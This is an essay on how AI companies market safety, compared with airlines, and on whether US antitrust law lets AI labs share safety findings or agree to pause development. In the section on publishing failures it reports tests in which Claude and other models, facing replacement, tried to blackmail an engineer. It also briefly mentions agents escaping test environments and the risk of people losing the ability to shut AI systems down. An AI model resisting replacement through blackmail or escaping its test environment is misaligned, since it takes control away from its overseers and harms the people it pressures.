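Passengers who wanted to switch to a safer airline would struggle to identify one. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, argued in INFORMS's *Head to Head, No Proof Major Airlines Are Safer* (1999) that differences in safety records "wither away" when two airlines compete on the same route. For example, airlines from rich countries did no better than airlines from developing countries on routes that both flew.

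Barnett also compared new US jet airlines with established ones. From 1987 to 1996, the newcomers made 3 million flights and had one fatal crash, the ValuJet disaster. The risk of death on established airlines was 1 in 7 million per flight. At that rate, 3 million flights would produce an average of 0.43 crashes with no survivors, so equally safe newcomers would have had about a one in three chance of at least one. Barnett disclosed that a law firm had hired him to defend ValuJet, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

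Crashes are now so rare that they are even less useful for comparing airlines' safety. *Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) estimates that the risk of death in the safest group of countries was 1 in 24.3 million flights from 2008 to 2017. At that rate, an airline with a million flights a year would lose the equivalent of one full planeload every 24 years, and an airline twice as safe would lose one every 49 years. A much older study, also titled *Airline Safety*, found that the accident records of 18 US airlines differed by less than chance alone would produce. It found large, real differences among 40 international airlines, though, so the similarity applies mainly to airlines of the same kind.

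Savage explains that in standard economic models, two airlines would both earn more if one offered high safety at a high fare and the other offered less safety at a low fare, because they would no longer compete on price alone. But an airline that spent more on safety could not prove that the money had made it safer, so passengers would not pay extra. Because passengers cannot judge safety, a struggling airline can also skimp on it without their noticing. Nancy Rose's study of 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986, which Savage describes, found that when an airline's profit margin fell from average to one standard deviation below it, its accident rate rose by 7.5%, though only among small and medium-sized airlines. Passengers do not need to compare airlines' safety partly because the FAA sets a minimum for all of them.

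### Anthropic's safety brand

Unlike the airlines, at least one AI company, Anthropic, advertises its safety. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela co-founded it after leaving OpenAI, partly over OpenAI's approach to safety. According to Gioino, Amodei has told Fortune that safety is the company's "highest-level focus", and this position has helped assure corporate customers that its models are less risky than its competitors'.

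In July 2026 Anthropic launched a television advertisement made by the agency Mother (Hall 2026, *Mother's new Anthropic ad*). It shows a burning house, a crowd under facial recognition, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones, while voices ask questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" The advertisement is titled "There's hope in hard questions", but many viewers did not find it hopeful. Landymore (2026) covered it under the headline *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "i thought this was satire". TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'* describes reactions as mixed and explains that the advertisement is part of a wider Anthropic project on people's hopes and concerns about AI.

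Gioino argues that Anthropic is making the mistake that airlines learned to avoid. Talking about danger reassures engineers, investors and corporate buyers, who might have trusted Anthropic anyway. A general audience comes away thinking that all AI companies, Anthropic included, are bringing about a dystopia, rather than that Anthropic is the careful company.

This is plausible, and the airline studies support part of it: fear of one company's product can spread to the whole industry. But those studies measured what happened after real crashes, and nobody seems to have measured how this advertisement affected public opinion. Gioino cites polls showing that nearly half of American adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, and that more than three-quarters of Americans trust it only rarely or sometimes. These polls show that people are worried, but they don't show that marketing is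 the cause. Amodei blames the industry for not yet delivering the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, but there is no good evidence for that explanation either.

Silence about safety would also do less for AI companies than it did for airlines. A company can keep reminders of danger out of its own ads, but it can't keep lawsuits and hacks out of the news. The public learned about the break-in at Hugging Face from news reports, and would have done so whatever Anthropic's television ads said.

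Anthropic has had more success with a different comparison. Its Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026 attacked advertising inside chatbots and promised that Claude would carry none. Fortune (2026) quotes the marketing columnist Mark Ritson, who called the campaign the first effective brand strategy in AI. Savage's reasoning suggests that this comparison worked better because customers can see whether a chatbot shows advertisements but not whether it would deceive its developer.

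### The race to the top

Amodei defends competing on safety by arguing that it starts a "race to the top". If one company adopts a safety practice and wins customers, staff or goodwill with it, the others copy it to avoid looking worse. Anthropic's best example is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

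The timing is consistent with Anthropic having caused the change, but doesn't prove it. The British government had also asked companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, and at another summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. Companies were probably responding to governments as well as to one another.

The argument for comparisons is stronger where regulation is weak. Airlines can keep quiet about safety because passengers assume that the government has checked the aircraft. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) makes this point and says that airlines benefit commercially from strict government regulation. It argues that ordinary regulation would probably work less well for AI, because the technology moves fast and developers know much more about it than regulators do. It recommends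 praising companies that meet safety standards and criticizing those that don't. No US regulator certifies a frontier model before release as the FAA certifies an airliner, so a company that stopped talking about safety would leave its customers with very little information about how safe its models are.

Published rankings, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, are one answer. In July 2025 the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C-. The Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek got Fs. No company scored better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

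Buyers should probably not make much of the gap between a C+ and a C, which is no easier to interpret than Air New Zealand's 1.5 points. The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a company can raise its grade by publishing better documents without making its models any safer. But the gap between a C+ and an F may still be useful. Savage thinks that passengers can recognise a "notorious" airline even though they can't rank the ordinary ones, and that this helps to explain why airlines don't all cut safety to the minimum. A ranking could likewise help buyers recognise the worst AI companies, which would give companies a reason to stay above the minimum.

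Even well-informed customers will push harder for some kinds of safety than for others. A company that buys an AI agent gets the full benefit if the agent doesn't delete its files. If the agent's developer also reduces the risk of a global catastrophe, the customer shares that benefit with everyone on Earth, including its competitors, and has little reason to pay for it. Customers also care about price and speed. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that developers are trying to stop customers from leaving for models that anyone can download and run, which can be cheaper and are considered safer by some people. A race to the top may therefore improve reliability a lot but do much less to reduce the dangers that Amodei writes about most.

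### Which findings companies share

The same distinction helps predict what companies will tell one another. Suppose a developer works out how to stop its model from wrongly refusing harmless questions. Customers notice the improvement at once, and the developer loses its lead if it tells its rivals how. Now suppose it discovers how AI agents can escape a test environment. If it warns a rival and the rival fixes its own tests, the developer loses no customers, and both are less likely to suffer a scandal that hurts the whole industry. OpenAI's 2019 article gives a precedent from nuclear power, where companies set up a body to evaluate one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident.

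Companies should therefore be fairly willing to share findings that protect everyone, but they have reason to do too little of that research, because each company pays for all of its own research and gets only part of the benefit.

Self-driving cars are a useful test of this distinction, because driving safely is most of what the product does. A company that has learned how to avoid hitting cyclists has a better car to sell. In *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus and colleagues studied why these companies are reluctant to share crash data and found that they treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. This is what the distinction predicts, and it suggests that AI companies will become more secretive about safety as it becomes a larger part of what they sell.

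The reported cases from AI companies fit less well. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors, and that it was also wary of research that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models. Withholding an unflattering finding of this kind spares the company embarrassment rather than protecting an advantage, and publishing it might help everyone.

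Other research stays unpublished because writing a paper takes time that researchers could spend on something else. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished, but this alone doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding anything.

De-identified sharing protects companies from embarrassment much better than it protects their competitive advantage. Google DeepMind might be willing to send an awkward result to a neutral body that removes its name, if anonymity can hold in a group of six companies. Removing the name would not help with the method for reducing wrong refusals, because competitors could use the method without knowing whose it was. A sharing system for AI should therefore begin with failures and hazards, which make up most of what ASIAS collects, and its designers should not expect companies to hand over techniques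 that improve their products.

### Selling safety while admitting failures

Anthropic has tried to advertise safety while also publishing its models' failures. In May 2025 it published a test in which its model Claude, faced with replacement in a fictional company, tried to blackmail an engineer. Many news stories treated this as a defect peculiar to Claude. Anthropic then ran similar tests on other companies' models, and many of them also attempted blackmail. Anthropic drew the worst headlines because it published first, but it continued to publish such results and to market itself as the safe choice.

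A company that advertises safety would do better to advertise things outsiders can check, such as independent audits or how quickly it warns others about a failure. It could then disclose an incident without contradicting its own advertising. Promising a clean record gives staff a reason not to find problems, and Kiwi's "perfect safety record" shows how little such a promise can mean.

Companies would also need to know that rivals will not use their reports in attack ads. ASIAS and the Frontier Model Forum already have rules against that. Neither set of rules requires anyone to stop advertising safety, and a joint promise to stop would raise antitrust questions. Rankings could help by giving credit for disclosure. The Future of Life Institute already looks at how companies report serious incidents. But if graders only count the failures that a company admits, the most secretive companies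 will rank highest.

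## Does antitrust law stop AI companies from sharing safety findings?

For the most part, it doesn't. US antitrust law lets competitors warn one another about hazards, as long as they don't use the exchange to coordinate prices or products. An agreement to hold back a new model carries much more legal risk, and a joint promise not to advertise safety falls somewhere in between. But the law is uncertain enough to make company lawyers cautious. In 2026, a public argument about slowing AI development made the simpler question of sharing findings harder to settle.

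### Three agreements under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts usually judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can sue, as can customers, who can recover three times their losses.

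Preventing accidents does not count as a benefit to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics rule that stopped engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so companies could not excuse an agreement by arguing that competition was dangerous. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing makes them careless.

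If a developer tells its rivals that its agents escaped a test through a badly configured server, and explains how to close the gap, each rival still decides for itself what to sell, when and at what price. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason to such an exchange, and harm to competition would be hard to show. The antitrust risk grows if the report also reveals what an unreleased model can do and when it will launch, because rivals could then adjust their own launches. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of scrutiny may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

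A joint delay is much closer to a restriction of output. Felstead's 2025 paper applies the law to four versions of a scheme in which developers pause work after a model shows dangerous capabilities:

- If a company pauses on its own, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If companies sign a contract to pause together, a court could condemn it as illegal per se.
- If each company promises an independent auditor that it will pause when anyone's model fails a test, the companies have a better case for the rule of reason. But one company's failure would still hold back another's products.
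- If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

Anthropic has argued that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. According to Lawfare, these details make a pause more likely to hold, but they also make it look like an agreement between competitors about when to release products.

The closest precedent for a promise not to advertise safety is *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The association's code prohibited misleading advertisements, but the FTC found that in practice it also blocked truthful claims about low prices and good quality. The FTC condemned the restrictions on quality claims after a brief analysis, and an appeals court upheld its decision. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a fuller analysis was needed, reasoning that patients cannot easily judge dental work, so limits on claims that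 nobody can verify might help them choose. The appeals court then found that the FTC had not proved its case.

People who buy AI models are in a similar position to those patients. But an agreement between developers never to compare safety would also suppress comparisons that are accurate and easy to check. In *PolyGram Holding v. FTC* (2005), the record companies PolyGram and Warner had agreed to stop discounting and advertising their older Three Tenors albums while they launched a new one. A federal appeals court ruled against PolyGram without requiring a full study of the market. AI developers would therefore take less legal risk by agreeing to publish evidence for their safety claims than by agreeing not to make any.

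Any one company can decide on its own to stop advertising safety. Airlines act lawfully in not advertising it if each has its own reasons. If the airlines in CAST had promised one another not to advertise safety, they might have to defend that promise in court.

### How airlines stay within the law

No statute appears to exempt CAST or ASIAS from antitrust law. The statute that protects airlines' voluntary safety reports, 49 U.S.C. 40123, restricts what the FAA may disclose and does not deal with antitrust. The FAA's involvement is not a complete defence either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and accepted their scheme to raise petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that the officials' acceptance did not make the scheme legal.

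The airlines' arrangement is probably lawful because ASIAS collects safety data rather than fares, and its members see combined results that do not identify a rival. Members also promise not to use these results commercially. CAST's measures are voluntary, so each airline keeps control of its own business. The FAA's presence helps mainly as evidence that the meetings are about safety.

The Justice Department did sue airlines over sharing information about fares. In its 1992 suit against eight airlines and the company that ran their shared fare database, it alleged that they used announcements of future fares to negotiate price increases. The airlines settled.

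Congress has also been stricter about agreements to fly less. Under 49 U.S.C. 41722, the government can call airlines together to discuss reducing flights at severely congested airports, but each airline must make its offer to the FAA, not to another airline, and the FAA must publish a transcript. The airline precedent therefore supports sharing safety findings under ordinary law, but joint limits on products only under close government supervision.

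In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research and patent-sharing programme to delay pollution controls. The companies settled that year. AI companies would create a similar problem if they shared safety research and also promised that none of them would adopt a safeguard before the others, because they would give up one of the main reasons to adopt it early.

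### Does fear of the law keep companies quiet?

Some of the best public evidence is testimony to Congress by Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes his remarks on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's model. Chinese companies have used this method to copy American models. Meserole said antitrust law made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

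Meserole is in a good position to know, but distillation is an unusual case. To stop it, rivals might have to agree to refuse service to the same customers, which could amount to an illegal boycott. Distillation also threatens the companies' revenue, so they have a commercial reason to want legal protection. The Forum's members already exchange information about jailbreaks and security vulnerabilities under existing law.

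Just Security also reports that in off-the-record discussions, employees of leading developers often blame limited cooperation on their lawyers' antitrust concerns. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several companies may need to call a rival the same day, and a lawyer who is unsure of the law will probably tell the researcher not to. The article concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Its authors have a stake in the argument because they had developed a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the 2026 bill and supports it.

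In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. Just Security argues that this increased the uncertainty. It probably did, since the guidelines gave lawyers a method for analysing a proposal, but the leading AI companies lost little protection. The main "safety zone" in the guidelines covered competitors with a combined market share of no more than 20%, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would almost certainly have exceeded together. It also excluded agreements that were illegal per se.

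The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and several antitrust experts on the Chamber's panel wanted them to restore safe harbors. One asked the agencies to bring back an older guideline on exchanging prices and costs in health care, which lawyers in many industries had relied on. It favored data that were more than three months old and that a third party had combined from at least five companies. The delay makes sense for prices, but a three-month-old warning about escaping AI agents is of little use.

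The government has dealt with this kind of doubt before, in cybersecurity. In April 2014 the two agencies found that companies were hesitating to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies announced that antitrust should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing. But such a statement cannot stop private lawsuits or claims under state law, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted the sharing of certain threat information from antitrust law. Just Security acknowledges that the statute may not have changed much about what was legal, but its main benefit was to make companies certain that they could share this information.

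The 2015 statute might already cover some AI findings, such as a software flaw that an agent used to break into another company's systems. Felstead sees some merit in this argument but recommends an explicit exemption for AI. Just Security says the statute does not cover the current risks.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, and two representatives introduced it in the House. It follows the 2015 statute but also covers agreements to delay AI systems. It would apply to six risks:

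- A hostile state (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
- People substantially lose the ability to monitor, contain or shut down an AI system.
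- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- Someone could gain unauthorised access to an AI system, either creating a substantial risk of any of the above or benefiting one of those four states.

The bill would let companies exchange information about these risks if they did so in good faith and only to reduce them. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The bill would not protect companies that used this sharing as a cover for price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanging price and cost information.

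The bill covers near misses, because it defines a risk as the *potential* for AI to cause one of these harms. A developer could warn its rivals about agents that nearly escaped a test. But the bill would not cover many other safety findings. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide, recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine or discriminates against job applicants does not clearly create any of the six risks. Companies could usually still share these findings lawfully under the rule of reason, but a cautious lawyer might advise against it because the bill does not cover them.

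Safety techniques that also improve a product are another difficult case, because the bill allows only an "insubstantial" part of an exchange to serve other purposes. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could help its developer keep control of it and also sell more subscriptions. If someone sued over the exchange, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose, and they would have to pay for a defence even if they won.

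The bill deals only with antitrust, so California could still use a company's incident report against it in a case about inadequate safeguards. Ordinary antitrust law would still apply to a joint promise not to advertise safety.

The provision on delays is much more controversial. The bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI solely to reduce one of the six risks, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or time limit. The department would have to keep the notice from the public. The government could still ask a court to stop the agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement would probably increase the risks overall.

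Felstead suggests another way to permit delays. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress allow restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing risk, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. The Schiff–Banks bill provides for some court review but lacks the transparency and time limits.

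Congress could pass the provision on sharing information without the one on delays. The sponsors mostly promoted the bill as a defence against foreign theft. A press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), lists Google as the only frontier developer endorsing the bill. It also quotes Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said that with legal protection companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Congress had enacted no exemption when AI subscribers went to court in September, and in November antitrust experts were still debating whether it should. If the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing the bill, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

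### The dispute over a waiver

Most of the argument in autumn 2026 was about slowing AI, not exchanging incident reports. On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

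Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant joint work on safety and Amodei meant limits on pace. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller supports Altman's view on safety work, saying that existing law gives companies more room for it than the debate over a waiver suggests.

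On September 18, four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, of agreeing to improve their models more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' favourable responses as acceptance.

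The subscribers will probably struggle most to prove that an agreement existed. Executives can praise a rival's essay without committing their companies to anything, and a court would want to know what each company had promised to delay. The court had not certified the case as a class action by early October (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

The case could still discourage companies from sharing findings. The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. It also cites Lehane's confirmation that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers do not object to companies asking Congress for an exemption. But a lawyer who reads the complaint may advise a company to say less in public about its joint safety work, or to keep that work separate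 from any discussion of pace.

Government officials were skeptical of the request. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines in 2024, so he may be more open to guidance than to a waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging," implying that the companies wanted to keep competitors out.

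The administration did support some voluntary safety measures. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company can adopt all of these without agreeing to delay anything.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A leading company can gain from an agreement that makes it harder for others to catch up, even if its fears are sincere. This is a good reason to distrust a private agreement on pace, but a much weaker reason to distrust an exchange of incident reports, which would help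 companies that are behind at least as much as the leader.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked its panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. According to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and objected to asking courts or agencies to weigh competition against safety. At least one was willing to accept an exemption. If most of these experts were content with guidance for a joint slowdown, guidance should also be enough for an exchange of incident reports.

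Amodei (2026) has since proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI systems' ability to improve themselves (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Elected officials would set the limits, and companies would not need an antitrust waiver to obey the law.

Companies that want to share safety findings can already ask the Justice Department to review a proposed collaboration, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion, but according to Just Security the answers often take months. In March 2020, the two agencies promised to answer questions about joint work on COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could make the same offer to AI companies that want to exchange incident reports, although a favourable answer would not prevent another private lawsuit like *Buist*.
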